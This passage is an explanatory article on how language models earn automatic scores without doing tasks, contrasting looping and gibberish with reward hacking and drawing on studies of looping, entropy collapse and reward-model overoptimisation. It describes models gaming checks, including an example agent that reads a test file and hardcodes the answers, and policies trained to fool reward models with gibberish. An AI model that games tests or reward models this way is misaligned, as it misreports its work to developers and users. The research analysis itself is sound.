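# Degenerate Failures and Competent Exploits in AI Models of Different Scale

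## How a model can earn a score without doing the task

Developers train and test language models with automatic scores. For example, a program may run tests on code a model wrote, or a second model may rate its answer. These scores are inexpensive but never measure exactly what the developers want, and models fail against them in two distinct ways. In a degenerate failure, the output breaks down: the model repeats one phrase until it reaches its length limit, writes gibberish, or gives the same few responses to every request. In a competent exploit, the model produces orderly output that earns the score without doing the task, using a strategy that depends on how the scoring works. The same underlying mechanism produces both, though people have some reason to associate degenerate failures with weak models and exploits with strong ones.

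### Text, one token at a time

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of one). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete, so every token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier mistakes.

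Temperature controls how random the draw is. The network produces a raw score u for each token, and the program divides it by the temperature τ and assigns the token a probability proportional to exp(u/τ). *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, gives the raw scores behind the example as 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At temperature 1, they yield the probabilities above. At temperature 0.5, "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" drops to 0.02. At temperature 2, the four probabilities range only from 0.15 to 0.35. Near zero, the program takes the top token every time, which tends to give repetitive text. At any higher temperature, the same model can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next.

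Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. Many also work as agents, meaning their output can include commands that a program carries out, such as opening a file or running code. An agent can read the test file if its developers left that file accessible.

### Training towards a score

Models first learn to predict ordinary text and are later trained with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) summarizes the training as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each question and adjusting the network towards the answers that scored well.

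The score can come from a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two responses people or a stronger judge would prefer and outputs that prediction as a single number. For code, the score more often comes from a test suite. In Lambert's example, a function for Fibonacci numbers is tested with three checks, and the reward is 1 if all three pass and 0 if any fails.

The training cycle does not check how an answer earned its reward. Suppose a policy attempts a programming problem sixteen times and four attempts pass, of which three are honest solutions and one is a trick that works only on the tests. Training makes all four more likely, but it cannot reinforce a trick that never appears among the attempts. If every attempt fails, or every attempt passes, the optimiser has no basis for favouring one over another, so a policy whose every attempt is a loop gets no training signal from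 the tests. For this reason, Lambert notes, many developers keep only the problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time.

Developers usually keep the policy near its starting point with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. It is the sum of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible outputs x, where P(x) is the new probability and Q(x) is the old one. If the reference model is split 50–50 between two tokens and the trained policy is split 90–10, the divergence is 0.37 with natural logarithms. If nothing had changed, it would be 0. Training then maximises the reward minus β times this divergence, and developers choose β to control how far the policy can move. The divergence does not depend on whether the outputs improved, so in this example it is 0.37 whether the policy now favours the better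 token or the worse one.

### What the score leaves out

The proxy reward is the score developers use to train or grade a model, such as the number of visible tests passed. The true reward is how well the output does what somebody wanted. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the two the proxy gap and treat the true reward as something developers never observe directly.

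Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a cleaning robot to show how easily a proxy reward can diverge from the true reward. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so the proxy favors the worse policy. If the proxy instead rewards the attic and bedroom at 1 each but not the kitchen, it is still incomplete, but it can no longer reverse the true ranking of two policies.

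Skalse and colleagues generalise this by defining a proxy as hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. They prove that once policies may choose at random in any proportion, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Random choice lets those frequencies vary smoothly, so unless one of the two exceptions holds, some small change in them raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

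The theorem concerns which policies exist, but whether training reaches the bad one depends on the model. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) pointed out early, in *Specification gaming*, that when the objective is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. The poorer algorithm can therefore end up closer to what the designer meant.

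When training does teach a model to earn a score without doing the task, the usual pattern is over-optimisation, or training past the point where a rising proxy reward still raises the true reward. Lambert describes runs in which the training score keeps climbing while output quality peaks and then falls. He thinks models trained on checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, are robust to this. Wang and colleagues disagree because a checker tests only the final answer, not how the model reached it. Lambert has a point, since flattery or a confident tone can't help code pass a unit test, but any code that returns the expected values will pass, even if it doesn't do the task.

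### Four outcomes of one coding task

Take an invented task: write a Python function, `second_largest`, that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. There are three visible tests. The list [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [7, 9] should give 7, and [10, 20, 30, 40] should give 30. One model writes this until it hits its length limit:

```
To find the second-largest number, first sort the list. Then
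sort the list. Then sort the list. Then sort the list. Then
sort the list. Then sort the list. Then sort the
```

Another model has opened the test file. It writes a short chain of thought, then code:

```
The tests only check three lists. A table holding those
three answers will pass.

def second_largest(xs):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (7, 9): 7, (10, 20, 30, 40): 30}
    return answers.get(tuple(xs), 0)
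```

The loop contains no function, so it fails every test and is useless. The lookup table passes every test but returns 0 for any other list, even [1, 2, 3]. It is just as useless as the loop, but producing it took some skill, because the model had to read the tests, work out that nothing else counted, and write code that runs.

Suppose a third model writes `return sorted(xs)[-2]`. This also passes all three tests, but on [4, 5, 5] it returns 5 when the right answer is 4. It is an accidental pass, which is a sincere but faulty solution that passes the visible tests. A correct version, `return sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, removes the duplicates first and passes the same three tests. But it fails if somebody adds a fourth test that requires `None` for a list with one element, a requirement that wasn't in the request.

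| | True reward high | True reward low |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy reward high** | Correct function, sound tests | Lookup table (competent exploit); `sorted(xs)[-2]` (accidental pass) |
| **Proxy reward low** | Correct function, unfair fourth test | Loop (degenerate failure); also any ordinary wrong answer |

Both kinds of mismatch between proxy and true reward are common in practice. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives a model a real issue report from a software project and runs the project's tests on the model's patch. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems in the benchmark's human-checked version that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. On at least 16% of the whole benchmark, therefore, a model may get a low proxy reward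 even when its true reward is high.

Tests can also pass incorrect patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) treats the developers' tests as necessary but insufficient, and distinguishes tests that never run the code a patch affects from tests that run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that pass all the developer tests and traced 36.4% of the certainly incorrect ones to faulty extra changes in the program's behaviour. An extra change that doesn't help pass any test looks much more like a mistake than a strategy, so many of the passes in this cell are probably accidental.

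A pass rate counts correct code, honest mistakes and exploits alike if they pass the tests. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, but we can't tell from those two figures how much of the gain is correct code. Running more tests helps, but it doesn't settle which kind of failure a bad pass was. On ten more lists, five of them with a repeated maximum, the lookup table would fail nearly all and the honest mistake only five. A subtler exploit could also fail five, but unlike the honest mistake, it would depend on how the scoring works.

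The table also misplaces one kind of exploit because it sorts outputs rather than methods. If an agent copies the right answers from a file that the grader left accessible, the output is correct and both rewards look high. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) handles this by scoring correctness and exploitation separately, so a single run can count as both correct and an exploit.

### Reward hacking and specification gaming

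Researchers have no settled vocabulary for earning a score without doing the task. In the broad sense, "reward hacking" means earning proxy reward without the intended result, whether or not the model understands what it is doing. This includes the lookup table and a policy that repeats rare tokens because a flawed reward model scores them highly. Krakovna and colleagues define "specification gaming" as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and most authors use the two terms interchangeably. Thaman uses "reward hacking" only for exploits aimed at the scoring mechanism and "specification gaming" for the rest. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses "specification gaming" both as a synonym for reward hacking and as one of its six types.

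A rival definition would change the results as well as the labels. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy. Suppose the base policy truly solves 40 problems in 100 and the trained policy passes the visible tests on 90. Under this definition, the trained policy has hacked the reward if it truly solves 35 problems, but not if it truly solves 45, even if it faked the other 45 passes. A base model that solves nothing on a task of this sort has a true reward of zero, which training cannot lower, so no policy trained from it could ever qualify. This is a serious drawback when comparing weak and strong models, and the broad sense is more useful.

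The word "degenerate" can also mislead. Krakovna and colleagues call it a "degenerate solution" when a robot arm, rewarded for the height of a red block's bottom face, flips the block over instead of stacking it. This is a competent exploit, and the arm's behaviour has not broken down.

### What grows when a model grows

"Scale" by itself usually means parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the network. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Jurafsky and Martin put the range within model families at under a billion to many trillions. But a model can also be scaled up by training it on more text, using more computation in training, doing more reinforcement learning, or letting it reason longer before answering.

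These axes are hard to study separately because they tend to change together. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2022 result that the best parameter count and the best amount of data both rise with roughly the square root of the training computation, so a hundred times the computation calls for about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. Lambert adds that heavy reinforcement learning often makes a model write longer responses. Some comparisons, however, hold one axis fixed. Thaman's benchmark includes DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a 671-billion-parameter design and the same pretraining but were trained differently afterwards. Parameter count therefore cannot explain any difference in how often they exploit the scoring.

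The first questions are whether competent exploits replace degenerate failures as models grow, whether the two overlap, along which axis the change occurs, and whether it is gradual or sudden.

The second question is about detection. Researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose a detector gives two bad transcripts 0.9 and 0.4, and two good ones 0.5 and 0.3. The bad transcript scores higher in three of the four possible bad-good pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC depends on both the detector and the cases it is tested on. A program that counts repeated phrases would catch the loop above but miss the lookup table. Only experiments can show whether better detectors have the same limitation, and whether tools built to catch exploits still work on weaker models.

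## Degenerate failures: looping, gibberish and collapse

A degenerate failure is output so broken that it would be useless for any task under any scoring rule. The loop in the `second_largest` example would be just as useless if the task were to write a poem or prepare a tax return. The lookup table is different, because it makes sense to anyone who knows the three visible tests. If a reader can spot a failure without knowing the scoring rule, it is probably degenerate.

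A reader can spot looping or gibberish in a single response. Collapse into a few fixed responses is harder to spot because each response may read well on its own, so the reader has to compare responses to different prompts.

A failure can be degenerate whether or not the model could do the task. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning often finishes the mathematics, begins to present its answer, and then repeats sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text" indefinitely.

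A breakdown can come from the sampling rule that picks each token, from the probabilities the model learned, or from later reinforcement learning that distorts those probabilities. Anyone running an open model can change the sampling rule in a moment, but correcting the probabilities takes further training.

### Decoding, the early explanation

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., April 2019) drew wide attention to problems with decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. It showed that models of GPT-2's generation wrote generic, repetitive text at low temperature and under beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one. As a remedy, the paper proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9. This keeps some randomness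 but excludes the many unlikely tokens.

In August 2019, Welleck and colleagues changed the training instead. Their method, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty that lowers the probability of repeated text. Pipis and colleagues recount that looping then became less severe as models grew and their training data improved. It came back with reasoning models, whose training text contains a lot of backtracking and rechecking. Most providers now recommend running these models at a fairly high temperature to avoid looping.

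If the drawing rule were the whole cause, different models under the same rule should loop about equally often. They don't.

### Errors in learning

Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They sampled 20 responses for each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as a loop if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

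The test is strict to avoid flagging harmless repetition. When the researchers relaxed it to a 10-token sequence appearing 10 times, the share of flagged responses from one model, QwQ-32B, rose from 4% to 49%. They read responses that only the relaxed test had flagged and found nearly all of them harmless, such as a long calculation that kept reusing one algebraic expression.

At temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses, compared with 49% for the 7-billion version and 37% for the 32-billion version. All three were made by distillation, which means training a "student" model on text from a stronger "teacher", here DeepSeek-R1. In another family, OpenThinker3, the 1.5-billion student looped in 30% of responses and its teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%.

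The difference in looping between student and teacher is the most informative of these results, because a student that had copied its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop just as often under the same sampling rule. The student's extra loops must therefore come from errors in what it learned.

Looping is also more common on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the 15 problems in each of the four exam papers by the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then took the five easiest and five hardest from each. At temperature 0, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of its attempts at the hard problems and 13% of those at the easy ones.

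#### Why a hard step leads to an easy one

Their Proposition 3.1 explains how a student can learn to repeat itself from a teacher that seldom does. Suppose there are n equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next step. In every situation, the teacher takes the right step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. The student can't tell the n situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Write q₀ for its probability of the easy step and qᵢ for its probability of the i-th hard step. Its average training loss is

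```
loss = −p · log(q₀) − ((1 − p)/n) · [log(q₁) + … + log(qₙ)]
```

A loss of this form is lowest when each step's probability equals its frequency across all situations. The easy step occurs with frequency p in every situation, so q₀ = p. Each hard step occurs in only one of the n situations, so qᵢ = (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the right step 70% of the time. The student divides that 0.7 equally among five candidates, giving each 0.14, and gives the easy step 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy step. If that step leads back to the same situation, as restating a fact usually does, greedy decoding picks it again and the model loops.

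With n = 2, each hard step gets a probability of 0.35, more than p = 0.3, so the model advances, although it takes the right step only half the time. It loops once (1 − p)/n falls below p. For p = 0.3, this happens when n exceeds 2.33, so confusion among three candidates is enough to cause a loop.

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small network of about 85 million parameters on a path-finding puzzle. A start point leads to a junction with five branches, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back towards the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the branch is the only hard part. Under greedy decoding, the network often moved back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of trials, compared with the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random. With shorter branches,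 which make the right choice easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

In the puzzle, training failed to find the correct solution even though the network had enough parameters to represent it. A network with too few parameters can also fail to learn the correct solution, which would explain why smaller models in a family loop more.

Real reasoning text is messier, but one case fits the account well. In an AIME problem, twelve letters are paired at random into two-letter words, the words are sorted, and the task is to find the probability that the last one contains G. The student model, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3, eventually kept restating that each word is its two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations from the student and 50 from its teacher, all at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge,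 found a useful insight in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's.

#### Errors that persist

A model can also loop when no step is hard. In a second version of the puzzle, the training examples choose a branch at random, follow it to the end, and return to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect learner would give each of the five branches a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were off by perhaps 0.05 either way, and a branch that was slightly ahead on the first visit tended to be ahead on the second, so greedy decoding kept returning to it. The most-visited branch averaged 11.84 visits per trial, and the network reached the goal only 44.43% of the time.

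The bias toward repeating a branch must already have been in the learned probabilities, rather than coming from the network copying its own earlier choice. The second-ranked branch also stayed the same between consecutive visits 60.29% of the time, and greedy decoding never takes that branch, so there was no earlier choice to copy.

Either kind of loop also becomes more likely to continue once it starts. In two real traces, the probability of the top token climbed towards 1 after the repetition began. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first puzzle by making one training example in a thousand a pure loop. The network behaved normally at first, but after a few repetitions it became almost certain to keep repeating. A few repetitive web pages in the training data might have the same effect on a large model.

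#### What temperature fixes

A higher temperature breaks loops by making sampling more random, but it does not change the probabilities the model has learned. This limitation matters more when those probabilities are less accurate.

In a version of the first puzzle whose training examples included some wrong branches, the network at temperature 1 needed 67.4 tokens on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal within the token limit only 72.25% of the time. It no longer looped much, but it still gave too little probability to the right branch and wandered. In the second puzzle, the errors were too small to show at temperature 1, where the network averaged 29.56 tokens and its teacher 29.92.

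So raising the temperature fixes neither fault, but for small persistent errors it works as well as a fix in practice, as long as the temperature stays high. A lasting fix requires changing the training. In the second puzzle, Pipis and colleagues rewrote the training examples to favour branches not yet visited, and greedy decoding then reached the goal every time.

### Loops that begin before the words repeat

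Counting repeated sequences detects a loop only once the wording repeats, but a model can start repeating its reasoning well before then. On a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the same OpenThinker3 model made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. It then repeated essentially the same faulty argument five more times before making a new mistake.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied this pattern on LoopBench, a set of 700 problems built to provoke loops. Some problems ask for long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of digits. Others require tracking many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked disks. The paper describes numerical loops, in which a string of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, and statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat.

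To find repetition in meaning, they averaged the model's internal activations over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters by similarity. Two sentences like "Let me recheck the second condition" and "Perhaps I misread condition two" would probably fall into the same cluster, though they share few words. In the statement loops they plotted, the text began cycling through the same few clusters noticeably before any sentence repeated word for word. Most sentences in those clusters expressed doubt, with openings like "Wait", "But" and "Maybe".

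Similar activations are only a proxy for similar meaning, and the detailed analysis covers just two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Still, Pipis and colleagues saw the same order of events in their traces, where the model got stuck on the problem before it began repeating its wording. Duan and colleagues use that early phase to predict loops.

Once the wording repeats, the loop is very hard to leave. Duan and colleagues found that the models attend mainly to the start of the text and to the most recent tokens. When the recent tokens are all repetition, more repetition becomes more likely, and the model's uncertainty about the next token drops almost to zero.

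### Collapse during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can break a model that worked before. Researchers usually monitor for this with entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It equals −Σ p · log p over those tokens. A 50–50 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 split has 0.33, and putting all the probability on one token gives 0.

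Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. Entropy dropped steeply at the start of every run that had no measures to prevent it, and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the drop and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

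#### Why rewards narrow a policy

A choice between two approaches illustrates the cause. Suppose a policy takes approach A with probability 0.7 and approach B with probability 0.3, and only A gives the right answer. The average reward is 0.7, so A's advantage (its reward minus that average) is 0.3 and B's is −0.7. In the simplest form of the training, each approach's raw score changes by the learning rate times its probability times its advantage. With a learning rate of 1, A's score rises by 0.21 and B's falls by the same amount. The probabilities become 0.78 and 0.22, and entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.53.

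If B had been the right approach, the same arithmetic would have moved the probabilities to 0.61 and 0.39 and raised the entropy to 0.67. Rewarding an unlikely choice therefore raises entropy. But a reasonably good model is right more often when it is confident, so most rewards go to choices that were already likely, which lowers entropy. Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance between probability and advantage. Entropy falls whenever the two tend to be high together, as they did throughout training in their test run.

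Later measurements support the formula. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared successive saved versions of models from 11 training runs, and a covariance estimate of this kind predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases. None of the runs had failed, however, so the result describes ordinary narrowing better than a breakdown.

#### When narrowing becomes a failure

A policy that writes the same correct proof on every attempt has very low entropy, so low entropy by itself is not a degenerate failure. The danger is that the policy stops trying anything else. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which point it had stopped exploring.

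*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes how this can become a self-reinforcing decline. Rewards guide training only when attempts at the same problem score differently. If each of g attempts passes with probability p, the expected variance of their rewards is p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g. With eight attempts, that is 0.22 when p is 0.5 but only 0.009 when p is 0.01. A policy that has settled on a wrong approach passes so rarely that its rewards hardly ever differ. The parameters still change, because the optimiser carries over momentum from earlier updates and shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. These changes are unrelated to the task and degrade the model's abilities, which makes success even rarer.

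Cui and colleagues fitted accuracy in their runs with the curve R = −a · exp(H) + b, where H is entropy and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. On this curve, accuracy rises only as entropy falls, and it reaches its maximum of b − a when entropy reaches zero.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, got around it by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the run without the term. The curve seems to describe training without intervention, and Cui and colleagues themselves doubt that it is universal.

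Jin and colleagues also found that narrowing makes a model's confidence less informative. Before training, their 7-billion-parameter model generally gave its correct responses higher probability than its incorrect ones. Training raised the probability of both and shrank the gap between them. The model lost more entropy when its training data was less varied.

#### The opposite breakdown

In some failed training runs, entropy shoots up. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls this entropy explosion, where the policy becomes so random that noise drowns out the learning signal. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, studied it in two models of about 4 billion parameters on three datasets. They called a run collapsed if its reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed down for at least ten. In all four combinations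 of model and dataset they examined, the reward crashed just as entropy rose sharply.

For each token in a training update, they then estimated whether the update would raise or lower entropy. When they blocked the updates that would raise it most, training stayed stable in all four cases. When they also blocked the ones that would lower it most, training collapsed earlier than with no blocking at all. On one set of mathematics problems, it collapsed at about 250 steps instead of 500. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, because making fewer updates would not by itself have produced opposite effects.

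A mismatch between two programs can start such a spike. Developers usually generate responses with one program and compute the training updates with another. Both load the same parameters, but differences in numerical precision and the order of calculations lead them to assign different probabilities to the same token, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The difference is normally tiny. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports typical differences of around 0.001 in affected responses, but also single tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the generating program and as low as 0.01 in the training program. Responses with such tokens became more common as entropy exploded and reward declined.

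One bad token can do a lot of harm, though the token itself may not be the main cause. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), training still collapsed when the updates excluded only the tokens that the current policy had come to consider very unlikely. Most of the damage came from the tokens after them, because training kept adjusting how the model continues a text that it would now almost never write.

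#### How gibberish gets into correct answers

*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a milder fault in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A stray token, such as a Tibetan character, would appear in the middle of otherwise sensible reasoning. The model then carried on almost as if nothing had happened. The developers traced the sequence of events:

1. On a difficult problem, the model is unsure how to continue. Around the stray tokens, the three likeliest tokens typically held about 0.7 of the probability, which left a lot for everything else.
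2. "Everything else" is an enormous number of tokens. If 100,000 of them share a probability of 0.1, each has a one-in-a-million chance, but one draw in ten will still land on one of them.
3. The model recovers, finishes the problem and gets the right answer.
4. The reward makes the whole response more likely, including the stray token.

The habit can then reinforce itself. In the worst version of the model the developers tested, 19.9% of responses contained suspected gibberish. They switched to min-p sampling, which excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With that fraction set to 0.00001, the share fell to 0.1%.

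The reward here was for a correct answer that happened to contain a stray token, unlike cases where a flawed reward model scores the gibberish itself highly. Raising the temperature, which helps a model escape loops, also works against the remedy here because it gives more probability to the tokens that min-p removes.

### Does size cure it?

Within a model family, larger models loop less often on a fixed set of problems, but LoopBench gives reason to doubt that degenerate failure is simply a weakness of small models.

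| Model (parameters) | Pipis and colleagues: loops on AIME | Duan and colleagues: statement loops on LoopBench | Duan and colleagues: numerical loops on LoopBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 76% | – | – |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 49% | 45% | 17% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14 billion | – | 37% | 19% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 37% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | – | 10% | 19% |
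| Qwen3, 14 billion | – | 5% | 22% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | – | 4% | 26% |

Comparisons within each column are fair, but the AIME column can't be compared directly with the other two. Pipis and colleagues used temperature 0, whereas Duan and colleagues used 0.6 and a penalty on repeated tokens, and the two groups defined loops differently.

Duan and colleagues conclude that looping has no significant correlation with size. Qwen3's total looping rate does stay near 30% at all three sizes, but the two kinds of loop change in opposite directions. Between 8 and 32 billion parameters, statement loops, which come from getting stuck in an argument, fall by more than half, while numerical loops, which come from writing out long strings of digits, rise from 19% to 26%. In this family, only statement loops seem to fade with size.

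Training matters at least as much as model size. An ordinary instruction-following Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters produced statement loops on under 1% of LoopBench problems, while the R1-distilled reasoning model of the same size did so on 36%.

Harder problems can also cause loops in a model that seldom loops otherwise. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that for every model, however large, some problems are hard enough to make it loop. QwQ-32B almost never looped on AIME but did so on 30% of LoopBench, whose tasks Duan and colleagues chose because they cause loops. Difficulty alone isn't enough, since the same model looped on only 0.5% of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The problems that make such a model loop are long and have many similar steps, so it is easy to lose track.

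Capable models can also loop. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones, because they reached the answer more often and then got stuck presenting it. A capable model can also continue a loop that another model started. When Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B a text in which its student model had already begun repeating itself, all five of its greedy continuations stayed in the loop, although it had found the mistake every time when it continued from an earlier point in the same text.

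Commercial models from 2025 did better but still looped. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with extended reasoning on, looped on about 5% of LoopBench, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 looped on 16%. Their developers have not published the models' sizes, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to scale.

Policy narrowing in reinforcement learning depends even less on model size, since Cui and colleagues saw it in every model they trained, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Preventing it helped the larger models more. Their most effective fix, which restrains the few tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy, raised average accuracy by 2.0 percentage points at 7 billion parameters and by 6.4 at 32 billion. They suspect that the larger model could still have learned more good approaches than the smaller one, and that the collapse had prevented this.

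## Nonsense and tics that earn high reward

When the score comes from a reward model, broken or odd text can score highly because of its fault. By contrast, a loop gets no reward from a test suite, and the stray Tibetan characters described earlier only accompanied answers that were already right. Anyone can see the fault without knowing the scoring rule, which suggests a degenerate failure, but the fault is also a result of how the scoring works, which suggests an exploit.

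### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained language models to produce nonsense that a reward model would rate highly. Language models handle text as numbered tokens, and each model family has its own table matching numbers to pieces of text. A policy, Qwen3-8B, answered an ordinary prompt, and a program decoded its token numbers with the table of another family, Llama, which turned fluent writing into nonsense. The reward model scored the nonsense, and reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to raise that score. In a second version, the policy and the reward model shared a table, but the program shuffled the policy's tokens according to a fixed random rule.

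The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. On 100 test prompts, GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48, while the gibberish averaged 33.64 with the swapped table and 43.78 with the shuffled tokens. All 800 responses in the shuffled version scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the trained policy repeated strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. This output scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

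The reward model does not favour nonsense in general. Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never outscored GPT-5, and the shuffled responses averaged −18.15 before training began. Training had to find particular patterns, and some of them worked only at full length. With the swapped table, the first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about 7 on average, but the full 2,048 scored more than 30. The method also worked on a second reward model, built on Qwen, where the gibberish averaged about 15 to 17 and GPT-5's answers about 8.

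This was a deliberate attack in which the researchers scrambled the text and set no penalty on KL divergence, so nothing kept the policy near ordinary language. In normal training, a policy starts out fluent and would almost never produce such a string for training to reinforce. The experiment shows that a leading reward model has these faults, but it doesn't measure how often a policy would find them in ordinary training.

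Milder cases occur in ordinary training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes models that learned to write stories with their own verification as the reward, and began inserting stray tokens into otherwise readable prose. In one story, a run of underscores and symbols interrupts a sentence about a reporter who covers missing cats. The paper calls this reward hacking, but a stray token in a high-scoring story may either have raised the score or have appeared by chance, as the Tibetan characters did. Deleting the token and scoring the story again would show whether it had raised the score.

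An exploit can also end in a breakdown. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy exploited this until the training run collapsed. Someone who saw only the end of the run might call it a degenerate failure, although the cause was a flaw in the reward.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Even moderate optimisation against a reward model eventually does harm, and the harm is regular enough to fit a formula. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found this at OpenAI using GPT-3 series models, and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward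 models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies.

The researchers optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and the true reward starts at 0, the results followed these curves:

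```
best-of-n:               R = d(α − β·d)
reinforcement learning:  R = d(α − β·log d)
```

The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

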